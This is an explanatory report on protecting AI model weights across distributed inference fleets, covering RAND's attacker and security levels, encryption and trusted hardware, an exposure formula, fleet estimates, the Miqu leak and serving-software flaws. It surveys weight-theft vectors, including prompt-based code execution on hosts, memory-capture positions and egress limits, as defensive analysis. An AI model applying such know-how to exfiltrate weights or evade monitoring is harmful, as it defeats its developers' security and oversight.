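# Securing model weights across globally distributed inference fleets

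## How model weights are served and who might steal them

Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that training adjusts to improve its answers. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its owner's involvement. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers therefore keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable of their time) secret and sell only access to the models, which lets customers send text and receive text back.

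Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and a company's inference fleet is all the servers that do this for it, across every site and partner. Serving users worldwide takes many machines, and each group of machines that answers requests needs its own complete copy of the weights. Copies of the secret weights are therefore stored in many places, often in data centers that other firms own and staff. The company has to stop anyone from stealing any copy or altering one unnoticed.

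*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research institute RAND (2024), is the standard reference on weight theft. It argues that weights deserve more protection than a developer's other secrets because they combine everything that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such a model requires computing power, data and methods, whereas a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which might be inferred from the structure of the weights, and the hardware to run it, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

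The thief also escapes the owner's safeguards, many of which are separate programs that run around the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a close reading of a company document by the security blog ai.rud.is. They differ in that Fable 5, which Anthropic offers more broadly, has a wider set of blocking filters. Someone who copied either model's weights would have the model without the filters.

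The owner also cannot take stolen weights back, because it cannot disable a copy on someone else's disk the way it can disable an access key. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling vendors obtained a key that let them use several Anthropic models, including an unreleased one, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody had reached any weights. But RAND's report already counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly.

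### The path of a request

When a user in Madrid types a question into a chat app, the app sends the text over an encrypted connection to a gateway, which checks the account and applies usage limits. Filters may screen the text for dangerous requests. A router then picks a site with free capacity and a replica within that site. A replica is one complete copy of the weights, loaded on a group of accelerators that answer requests together. An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a GPU, Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. A host is the server that holds the accelerators and runs the serving software. A large model may need several hosts for one replica.

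Software on the host splits the question into tokens and batches it with other users' requests. The accelerators pass the tokens through the model's layers, multiplying by each layer's weights, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Generating each new token requires reading all or much of the weights again, so they have to be kept in the accelerators' own fast memory; a disk would be far too slow. The finished tokens travel back through the gateway to Madrid, often through a second set of filters.

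Inference doesn't require the weights to leave the machines that hold them. A thousand-token reply is about four kilobytes, while a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte, or about 250 million times as large. RAND considers this size an advantage for defenders because large transfers are easier to notice and block. Some developers take advantage of it with egress limits, which cap the traffic leaving the network. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at ten megabits per second, which gives a monitoring team time to react.

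A thief can also exploit ordinary access to the model's answers. RAND lists two such methods: model extraction, which reconstructs the weights from the answers, and distillation, which trains another model to imitate them. Unlike direct theft, these methods usually don't produce an exact copy, and they call for different defenses, such as limits on accounts and on what the answers reveal.

### Where the copies lie

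Weights are stored as files, usually split into many pieces, in a storage system that holds the master copy. Operators keep further copies on disks near the hosts so that replicas start faster. When a replica starts, the pieces travel over a network, perhaps between countries, into the host's ordinary memory, then over internal links into accelerator memory. The host may discard its in-memory copy once loading finishes, or keep it in a cache. Backups, crash dumps and unfinished transfers can leave fragments of the weights that no one intended to keep.

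Each of these places exposes the weights to different people. A storage administrator can access the files, and an eavesdropper on a cable can intercept the transfer. Someone with full control of the host's operating system can read ordinary memory and, without special protection, much of what is in the accelerators. A technician in the building can steal a disk.

Training and serving expose weights to different risks. During training, the weights change constantly on one large cluster or a few, and researchers need broad access to inspect and restart their experiments. Served weights no longer change, and they stay loaded for weeks or months on many separate replicas, on several makes of accelerator, and often on rented machines. One model can also exist in several versions, because engineers may convert it into a different format for each chip or round the weights to fewer bits so that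 it runs faster. The rounded versions are smaller, so they are quicker to steal.

Serving has two advantages for the defender. First, the weights file doesn't change, so it has a fixed fingerprint that software can use to detect an alteration. Second, hardly anyone needs to read the weights, because staff can start, stop and measure a replica without seeing them. But the hosts can't be fully isolated. RAND notes that customers expect the model to be online at all times, which limits how far a commercial developer can disconnect its hosts from outside networks.

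### Encryption, keys and trusted hardware

Encryption at rest protects the stored files. The owner encrypts each file with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key kept elsewhere, so a stolen disk or a backup sent to the wrong place is useless on its own. The owner then has to guard a key of typically 32 bytes instead of a terabyte of weights. However, no egress limit will catch the theft of 32 bytes, and a thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the data key to decrypt it.

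With encryption in transit, two machines prove their identity, agree on a temporary key and encrypt everything that passes between them, so someone who taps the cable can't read the data. But an attacker who records the traffic may be able to decrypt it later. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported on December 2, 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, though US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported the National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are already harvesting data to unlock once such breakthroughs mature. Weights lose commercial value quickly as newer models appear, so a delay of some years would make stolen weights much less valuable, but any dangerous capabilities could still do harm.

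Weights are hard to keep encrypted during use because an accelerator normally needs them decrypted to compute with them. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a frontier model. The practical alternative is to keep the weights encrypted in memory and on the links between chips wherever the hardware allows it, and to decrypt them only inside a protected boundary.

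A key management service holds the master keys, usually in tamper-resistant hardware that never releases them. To decrypt a file, a host sends the encrypted data key to the service, which checks the host's identity against a list of permissions, decrypts the data key, returns it and logs the request. The owner can revoke a host's access by changing the permissions, but this doesn't remove weights already in the host's memory. On rented machines, the cloud provider often runs this service too, so one company holds both the encrypted file and the means of decrypting it.

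A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so an administrator who copies that memory cannot read it. The owner of the weights still has to trust the chip's maker and the program inside the TEE. Physical attacks also remain possible. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes breaking through hardware protections and reading secrets from side channels, which are indirect signals such as a chip's timing or electromagnetic emissions.

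Attestation lets a remote party check what is running inside such an environment. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code and configuration, then signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The remote party verifies the signature, checks that the report is fresh and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. A key management service can refuse to release a key until that check succeeds. A design for confidential inference by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs is based on this mechanism. A match establishes which program is running but does not rule out flaws in that program.

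### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, and collected 38 attack vectors for gaining access to model weights, which it sorts into nine categories. Attackers had already used most of these vectors in the real world.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Using a software flaw unknown to its maker (a zero-day) |
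| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | A hidden backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure extra copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A prompt that makes the host run code |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps and side channels |
| Physical access | 7 | Reaching devices at another location |
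| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a vendor with access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing staff, or planting a job candidate |

RAND then defines five classes of attacker, from OC1 to OC5 (OC for "operational capacity"), by the resources behind an operation. OC1 covers amateurs, and OC2 covers professionals who look for easy targets. OC3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders (people whose jobs give them access). OC4 covers routine operations by capable states. OC5 covers rare, top-priority operations by the most capable states, with teams who tailor their research to a single target. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it.

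Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed to hold off the corresponding class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5. To assign defenses to levels, RAND asked its experts to score each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class, based on how likely a single operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with ordinary protections. A defense belongs at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it blocks. Eight vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but open to OC4 or OC5, which is partly why moving from SL3 to SL4 requires new kinds of defense.

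The scores are more certain for weaker attackers than for stronger ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking. They disagreed about side channels, physical intrusion, supply chains and what states can do, all areas where successful operations tend to stay secret. They generally agreed, however, that insiders are a serious risk. RAND thought its assessments might well understate the threat.

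RAND recommends, among other measures, that developers centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of tightly controlled and monitored systems, and reduce the number of people authorized to access the weights. Reducing access is compatible with worldwide service, since most uses of a model do not require reading its weights freely, and RAND suggests interfaces that resist copying. Centralization is only partly compatible, because a company can restrict where copies go and how many versions exist, but it cannot serve a large public from a handful of machines.

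The framework predates AI agents that can hack competently, so the size of an attacker's team may now be a poorer guide to its ability than it was in 2024. In September 2026 three researchers from a small Indian firm, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The effort was part of a bug-hunting program, as Rao (2026) noted in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. Breaking into a company is only one step towards stealing its weights.

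### Where the leading companies stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributed the rating to security reviews and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, who formerly worked for the White House National Security Council and has examined security at both companies, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well short of the security needed against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser and one of the experts RAND thanks in its 2024 report, said that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

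Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair complaint about precision, because an outside reviewer can miss both confidential defenses and faults. It therefore remains unclear whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly under it. A single grade for a whole company is also a coarse measure of a fleet's security, because a thief needs to steal only the least protected copy.

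The objection weakens the larger finding much less, because Anthropic had conceded that finding in August. In its risk report that month, Anthropic wrote that its weight protections were built to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that chain together novel zero-days, and wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, met the standard needed to stop them. Excluding insiders may also matter for SL3, because RAND counts disgruntled employees among the OC3 attackers that level should stop.

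Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is on a different scale from RAND's SL3. When Anthropic introduced them in 2025, it described them as measures against non-state attackers. The August report lists ten controls, according to ai.rud.is. Several make it harder to get in with stolen credentials: hardware security keys, approved devices only, and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. Others limit what an intruder can do once inside. Two people must approve access to weights, only approved programs may run, and the network has internal partitions and capped outgoing traffic. There are also restrictions on where files may be stored in the cloud. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how completely any one control covers the fleet.

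*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays Rosen's list of needed improvements, which includes isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access. Besides costing money, these steps could slow the development of new models, and isolating systems conflicts with the need to keep a commercial service online.

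In its August report, Anthropic gives three reasons why it expects securing model weights to get harder. First, attackers are gaining from better models faster than defenders can mature. Second, as the company closes legitimate routes to a model's abilities, through stricter customer checks or defenses against distillation, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. Third, the attack surface grows as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security is uneven.

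## How exposure grows with copies, sites and staff

A developer that doubles its serving capacity roughly doubles the copies of its weights, but the risk of theft doesn't necessarily double. Two hundred hosts in one building, run by one team with one set of administrator credentials, are close to a single target, because an intruder who gets those credentials can probably reach all of them. They form one trust domain, a set of machines that an attacker can take over together by compromising one operator, set of credentials or control system.

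### A formula for exposure

Suppose a fleet has n trust domains, and let q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ be the chances that an attacker compromises each of them within a year. Let c be the chance that an attacker gets in through something all the domains have in common, such as a flaw in the serving software. The weights stay secret only if the shared cause doesn't occur and every domain holds. If these events are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the chance of losing the weights is:

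1 − (1 − c) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real fleet, so the numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented fleet | Chance of losing the weights in a year |
|---|---|
| 40 independent sites at 1% each | 33% |
| The same sites as 3 domains at 1% each | 3% |
| 3 domains at 1%, plus a 5% shared cause | 8% |
| 4 domains at 1%, plus a 5% shared cause | 9% |
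| 2 domains at 1% and 1 at 10%, plus a 5% shared cause | 16% |
| 3 domains at 1%, plus a 1% shared cause | 4% |

The formula does not include the number of replicas. Ten times as many replicas in the same three domains would leave the result at 8%, provided each domain stayed as hard to compromise. Reducing the shared cause from 5% to 1% would halve the result.

The drop from 33% to 3% assumes that a domain of 13 sites is no easier to steal from than a single site. This is reasonable for an attack on a shared administrator account, but not for a stolen disk or a bribed technician, because every building adds its own disks and technicians. If each of 10,000 replicas had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of physical theft, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 10%. A real fleet's risk therefore lies between 3% and 33%. Encrypting disks and limiting what technicians can reach moves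 it towards the lower figure, and most of the remaining risk then comes from the domains and the systems they share.

Adding a domain, such as another provider, makes the service more reliable but the weights easier to steal. The whole service stops only if every domain fails at once, whereas an attacker can steal the weights by compromising any one of them. If three providers were each down 1% of the time, independently, all three would be down together for about 30 seconds a year.

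### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every compromise as a theft, but defenders may notice an intruder before a terabyte of data leaves the site. If they stopped half of all attempted thefts, the 8% in the example would fall to 4%. How often they would succeed against a capable state is very uncertain.

It also treats break-ins as untargeted, like fires. In practice, attackers look for the weakest site, and one who fails there can apply the lessons at the next. The policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that attackers have many possible ways in and need to succeed only once. Uneven security across sites is therefore a bigger problem than the average suggests. In the example with one domain at 10%, making the other two perfectly secure would only reduce the total from 16% to 14.5%, and the weak domain would probably attract more attempts.

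Some shared causes affect only part of the fleet. A flaw in one cloud provider's control plane (the software that deploys, configures and directs its hosts) affects only that provider, and a flaw in one make of accelerator affects only the sites that use it. A fuller model would have several overlapping values of c.

Finally, the formula applies to theft, not tampering. A thief who steals one copy has all the weights, but someone who alters one replica affects only the users whose requests go to it. Altering the master copy could affect everyone.

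### How large a fleet is

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish counts of their replicas, so any estimate has to start from their computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic at probably over 1 million. (The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator that analysts use as a common unit of computing power.) The OpenAI figure is firmer because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied partly on OpenAI's guess of 1.4 gigawatts in an internal memo.

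In May 2026 Epoch AI expected both companies' computing power to grow about fourfold during the year, which would give Anthropic at least 4 million H100-equivalents by now. That growth is consistent with Anthropic's compute spending, which, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The number of replicas a fleet can run depends on how many GPUs each one needs. The weights of a one-terabyte model alone need 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Users' requests also need memory, so 16 is a practical minimum, and operators may use much larger groups for speed. Any figure for the share of capacity that serves one model is a guess, because the totals include training, research and other models.

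| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 4 million H100-equivalents serving the model | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| H100-equivalents per replica | 128 | 64 | 16 |
| Resulting replicas | about 3,000 | about 16,000 | 100,000 |

The range is wide, and the true figure could lie outside it. H100-equivalents measure speed, not memory, so the calculation is different for newer chips. The totals also exclude the capacity cloud providers use to sell the models through their own services, which Epoch AI thinks would add roughly 25%. Copies on disks and in caches are not counted in the range either.

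The number of sites is somewhat easier to estimate. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that Anthropic will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. One of Anthropic's newer deals, according to Forkast, is for 133 megawatts in Norway. If every site were that size, Anthropic would have about 40. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a much larger data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Thirteen sites of that size would hold about 4 million H100-equivalents. Some sites may only train models, while the cloud providers' own services add sites in many regions (groups of data centers that a provider runs as separate units). The number of serving sites is probably between ten and a hundred.

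The number of trust domains matters more, and it is probably higher than three. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's compute suppliers as Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX, which now owns xAI and its Colossus data centers. Forkast adds Microsoft Azure and Volta Infra, the company behind the Norwegian deal. Including Anthropic, that makes seven organizations. If each is a separate domain with an invented 1% risk, the combined risk is 7%, or 11% with the 5% shared cause.

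Seven could be too many, since some suppliers may never hold a frontier model's weights. It could be too few if a provider's regions are so separate that an attacker would have to break into each one. Anthropic and its critics also disagree about whether a partner's staff count as insiders. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that the company plans to set up its own data centers. These would reduce the number of outside operators only if they replaced rented sites, and with demand growing so fast, Anthropic may use them alongside the rented sites.

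### Who can reach a host

Many kinds of staff work on a host or on the systems that control it. A rough list comes to 13 roles at four kinds of employer:

| Employer | Roles | What the access could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Serving-software engineers, on-call operators, key administrators | Changing the code that loads the weights, logging in to a failing host, approving access to keys |
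| Cloud provider | System-software engineers, control-plane operators, storage administrators, network administrators | Reading a host's memory, starting altered software, copying files or traffic |
| Data center | Repair technicians, building contractors, guards | Removing a disk, attaching a device, letting someone in |
| Suppliers | Chip and server makers, firmware authors, disk-disposal firms | Planting a flaw before delivery, recovering data after disposal |

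Across several providers and dozens of sites, thousands of people could easily hold these roles. Most of them can't read the weights as part of their normal work, and many would have to get past other protections before they could.

Some attackers don't need a role that grants access to the weights. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes three positions from which someone could copy a model without touching the serving software: another machine on the same network, perhaps another customer's; a neighboring accelerator on the same high-speed links; and a physical device on the connection between a host's processor and its accelerators. Serving software stores weights in memory in long, orderly blocks, so a raw capture can be enough to reconstruct the model. The paper's defense scrambles that layout with little loss of speed. It is meant to make theft take more effort, and it doesn't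 help against an attacker who controls the host's operating system.

The exposure formula also applies to people. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND center behind the weight-security report, did the calculation in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). If 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% confident in each of them, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is about 64%. Nevo doubts that any chief executive has 50 employees who deserve even that much confidence.

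Cutting the group to five people would lower the chance of a leak to about 10%. If a theft required two of the original 50 people to act together, the chance that at least two were willing would still be 26%, although they would also have to find each other. These figures assume that each person's willingness is independent of the others', which is wrong if one foreign service is recruiting several of them or if a grievance spreads through a team.

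Brundage is more optimistic because few people need direct access to the weights. He compares them to the private keys behind secure websites, which billions of people rely on and which their owners routinely protect from theft. The comparison works well for the number of people who need access, but less well for the number of machines. A private key can stay inside a few sealed devices, while a model's weights have to be present, in usable form, on every group of accelerators that serves the model.

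### The Miqu leak

A leak from the French developer Mistral shows how little protecting the main fleet helps when one outside party has a copy. On or about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of an unknown model, miqu-1-70b, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, users found that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark.

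Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral had trained the model from Meta's openly published Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked version was quantized, with its weights rounded to fewer bits.

In the formula, each customer with a copy was a separate trust domain with its own staff and its own q. Mistral could have guarded its own servers perfectly and still lost the model. The copy carried a watermark, which can help an owner recognize a model or trace its source, but the files were already public. Mistral made little effort to get them back, and Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

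The case is weak evidence about how often a guarded frontier model would leak. Mensch said the model was old and that Mistral had distributed it "quite openly", so the company had presumably accepted some risk. The explanation also comes from Mistral itself.

### One bug in many fleets

The SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, is a large example of the shared cause, c, in ordinary software. Intruders added a backdoor to a software company's updates. Nevo recounts that 18,000 organizations installed it, and that the attackers chose more than 200 of them to exploit and went undetected for about 14 months. Having separate staff, buildings and passwords did not protect these organizations.

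Serving software can connect AI fleets in the same way. In August 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in Triton, Nvidia's widely used program for running models. Each flaw looked minor, but together, according to Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, they could let a remote attacker without an account take over a server and possibly steal the model. Wiz reported the flaws to Nvidia on May 15, and Nvidia released patches on August 4. For those 81 days, operators using the affected component shared the weakness, however many sites or providers they had spread their models across.

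Using different software at different sites should make a common flaw less likely, but a second discovery that year shows how this can fail. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) found the same dangerous way of handling messages between machines in serving programs from Meta, Nvidia and several other projects. A malicious message could make a program run the sender's code. The flaw had spread because developers copied code from each other. One vulnerable file in SGLang, an open-source serving program, began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, another such program.

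Meta fixed its version in October 2024, and vLLM, Nvidia and Modular followed in May and June 2025. When Lumelsky published in November, SGLang had only incomplete fixes. SGLang's list of adopters included xAI and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

Lumelsky's employer and Wiz both sell protection against such flaws, and neither Lumelsky nor Wiz reported a theft of weights. A company that has adopted SGLang may not use it for a frontier model or leave it open to attackers, and the list of adopters names neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Still, these cases show that c can be nonzero even when two fleets have different owners or run different programs.

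The same kind of mistake was still turning up a year later. In October, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported a flaw in LMCache, an add-on that speeds up serving programs. The flaw had no fix when the security firm JFrog disclosed it. By default, other machines can't reach the vulnerable part, but an example configuration from the project opens it to the network. Two fleets with identical software can therefore have different chances of compromise.

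On November 8, 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to break into NEAR AI, a company that serves openly available models inside TEEs. According to the company's incident report (NEAR AI, 2026), the attacker ran code on one inference server and moved from there into other systems. They took account details of about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents, and could have watched requests on the first server, including those in confidential mode. The company then had to install a fix on all its inference servers.

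NEAR AI's report mentions no theft of weights, which would have been worth little anyway because the models were open. But the attacker got inside the TEE, where a closed model's weights would have to be available for use. The TEE didn't stop the attacker from exploiting a flaw in the program it was protecting, and attestation wouldn't have helped either, since the flawed program was the one meant to be running.

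The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) noted that the company had not named the affected versions of SGLang or said whether the project had released a fix. Other operators therefore couldn't tell from the company's account whether they had the same vulnerability.

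## Regional and global routing of Claude on Amazon Bedrock

Every added trust domain gives a thief another place to steal the weights, so a developer needs a good reason to put them in another region. The usual reasons are faster responses, spare capacity and laws on where customers' data may go. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Claude and other companies' models through Amazon Bedrock. AWS documents Bedrock's routing in enough detail to judge how many copies of the weights each reason justifies.

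### The three routing options

A Bedrock customer sends a request to one AWS region, the source region, and chooses how far AWS may move it from there. In-region routing keeps the request in the source region. Geographic routing lets AWS send it to a fixed list of regions in the same part of the world. Global routing lets AWS send it to any commercial region. The available options depend on the model. This table draws on AWS's documentation pages *Claude Opus 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, which cover models launched in July and September 2026.

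| Routing | Where Opus 5 requests can go | Where Fable 5.1 requests can go |
|---|---|---|
| In-region | N. Virginia, Stockholm, Ireland, Melbourne, Seoul, GovCloud West | GovCloud West |
| Geographic, US | N. Virginia, Ohio, Oregon; also N. California, central Canada or Calgary if the request starts there | Same as Opus 5 |
| Geographic, EU | Frankfurt, Stockholm, Milan, Spain, Ireland, Paris; also Zurich or London if the request starts there | Not offered |
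| Geographic, Australia | Sydney, Melbourne | Not offered |
| Geographic, India | Mumbai, Hyderabad | Not offered |
| Global | Any commercial region, from 33 source regions | Same as Opus 5 |

GovCloud West is one of two Amazon regions for US government work, neither of which takes part in global routing. Excluding these two, the in-region and geographic lists include 19 regions for Opus 5 and six for Fable 5.1, which AWS describes as Anthropic's frontier model. Outside North America, customers can reach Fable 5.1 only through global routing, so a German bank that must keep its prompts in the EU can't use it on Bedrock. The earlier Fable 5 had a European option at launch, according to AWS's *Model card Anthropic Claude Fable 5*, but a later version of the page, *Claude Fable 5*, lists only the US and global options. A shortage of accelerators could explain the limited availability as easily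 as caution about the weights.

Global routing costs about 10% less than geographic routing for both input and output tokens, according to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*. LLM Reference's *Using Claude Fable 5 on AWS Bedrock* (2026) lists $11 per million input tokens and $55 per million output tokens. If those are the geographic prices, the global ones would be about $10 and $50. A company that spends $1 million a month on geographic requests would save about $100,000 a month by letting AWS choose the region.

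These lists show where AWS may process a request, not where it keeps weights. For example, Cape Town is a source region for both models, but AWS could forward every request that arrives there. A provider that routes requests this way can accept them in 33 regions while keeping the weights in far fewer.

### The cost of distance

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A 10,000 km fiber path therefore takes 50 milliseconds each way, or 100 milliseconds per round trip. This delay occurs once per request, because one replica computes all the tokens and streams them back as they are ready. An answer that takes 20 seconds to generate arrives after 20.1 seconds, an increase of 0.5%.

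Opening a new encrypted connection typically takes two more round trips, which would raise the delay to 300 milliseconds. Customers can avoid most of the added delay by keeping connections open or connecting to a nearby region. On Bedrock, AWS carries forwarded requests over its own network and returns the answers through the source region, according to an AWS post republished by HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college. The extra round trips can therefore be between the customer and a nearby source region, even if the weights are on another continent.

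Whether 100 milliseconds matters depends on how long the user would have waited anyway. For text, the relevant measure is usually the time to first token, which is the wait before an answer starts to appear. With large hosted models, this is commonly about half a second to several seconds, and much longer if the model reasons first. The durations in this table are illustrative.

| Use | Time without the distance | Added by a 10,000 km path | Increase |
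|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answer | 20 s | 0.1 s | 0.5% |
| First token of a chat reply | 1 s | 0.1 s | 10% |
| First sound of a voice reply | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 20% |
| Agent, 200 calls of 20 s each | 4,000 s | 20 s | 0.5% |
| Agent, 200 calls of 1 s each | 200 s | 20 s | 10% |

An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task, often using the result of one call to decide on the next. Two hundred calls in sequence add 20 seconds of travel time, but the agent also waits for the model 200 times, so the delay is only noticeable if each call is short. Fable 5.1 always reasons before it answers, and AWS customers can't turn this off, so distance is likely to account for a small part of the total time.

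Developers can also move the agent instead of the weights. If the agent's software runs in the same region as the model, the 200 round trips take almost no time, and only the instructions and the final result have to cross the ocean. But the customer's files may have to move too.

Voice products have the strongest case for keeping copies of the model near users. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns in conversation, and 100 milliseconds of network travel uses up half of that. The service also has to detect that the speaker has finished, generate a reply and start producing sound. Opus 5 on Bedrock neither accepts nor produces audio, so a voice product needs separate speech software, which adds more delay. Even for voice, a small model near the user could handle the conversation and pass difficult questions to a distant frontier model, so the weights copied to many places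 would be the less valuable ones.

Moving a copy of the weights from 10,000 km away to 5,000 km saves 50 milliseconds per round trip, but moving it from 1,000 km to 500 km saves only 5. Latency is therefore a fair reason to keep a copy on each of several continents, but a poor one for keeping copies in eight European regions.

### Spare capacity and data laws

AWS introduced global routing for Claude in September 2025, starting with Sonnet 4. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) presented it as a way to absorb bursts of traffic and get more work out of the available machines. Demand peaks during local working hours, so accelerators in one part of the world are often idle while those in another are overloaded.

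Suppose three regions each need 100 replicas at their daytime peak and 40 at other times, and their peaks never overlap. If each region serves only its own traffic, they need 300 replicas in total. Sharing the load cuts this by 40%, to 180, but all three regions still hold the weights because each has to help the others. The number of trust domains stays the same, so the risk of theft hardly falls.

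Data laws are harder to comply with when data is processed in another country. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data outside the bloc, although companies can often make them legally with approved contract terms. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store their payment data only in India, though they can process it abroad if they delete the foreign copy within a day. Customers also set their own limits, sometimes stricter than the law, because keeping data in one jurisdiction is easier to explain to a regulator.

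AWS's geographic lists follow these borders closely in Europe, where a request from Frankfurt cannot go to London or Zurich, which are outside the EU. They follow them less closely in North America, where a request from central Canada or Calgary can go to the United States. The geographic lists do not change, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, but the global list can grow as AWS opens regions. A customer who chooses global routing could later have requests sent to countries that aren't on the list today.

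The rules on where data is stored can also differ from the rules on where it is processed. According to the post that HKU SPACE republished, logs and other stored data stay in the source region even if AWS processes the request elsewhere. But AWS warns that it may store prompts and answers in some destination regions to detect abuse, including regions the customer never enabled. To use Fable 5.1, customers must accept a data-retention setting that lets AWS review their data.

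All these rules concern the location of customers' data, but in practice they also determine where the weights must be, because a prompt can be processed in the EU only if there is a copy of the weights there. A law written to protect Europeans' data can therefore require an American company either to send its weights to Europe or not to offer the model to some customers there. The company can still choose how many copies to send. Two well-protected EU regions, one as a backup for the other, would satisfy a rule about EU processing as well as six would.

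### What regional isolation contains

A provider that keeps copies of the weights in many regions can try to stop a break-in at one region from spreading to the others. It can give each region its own encryption keys, accounts and control plane, and roll out new software to a few regions at a time.

| Separate for each region | What it limits after a breach | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | A stolen key decrypts only that region's files | Using the same key for every copy |
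| Accounts | A stolen login works only in that region | One identity system that every region trusts |
| Control plane | An intruder can't start altered software elsewhere | A central tool with power over all regions |
| Staged rollouts | A bad update reaches only some hosts at first | Sending urgent fixes everywhere at once |

These measures contain tampering much better than theft, because isolation stops an intruder from moving on to the next region, but a thief who already has the weights doesn't need to move on. Even with perfect isolation, the invented 1% risk per region from the exposure formula gives a chance of losing the weights of about 6% for six regions and 17% for 19.

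Isolation between regions protects the weights when a break-in starts in a region without a copy. If some of the 33 source regions only forward requests, an intruder in one of them finds no weights there and must get through another barrier to reach a region that holds the model. This is a good reason to accept requests in many regions but run the model in only a few.

Staged rollouts depend on someone noticing a problem before the next stage, so they work well for updates that crash servers or slow them down. But the backdoored SolarWinds updates circulated for about nine months before anyone found them, far longer than a provider would wait between stages.

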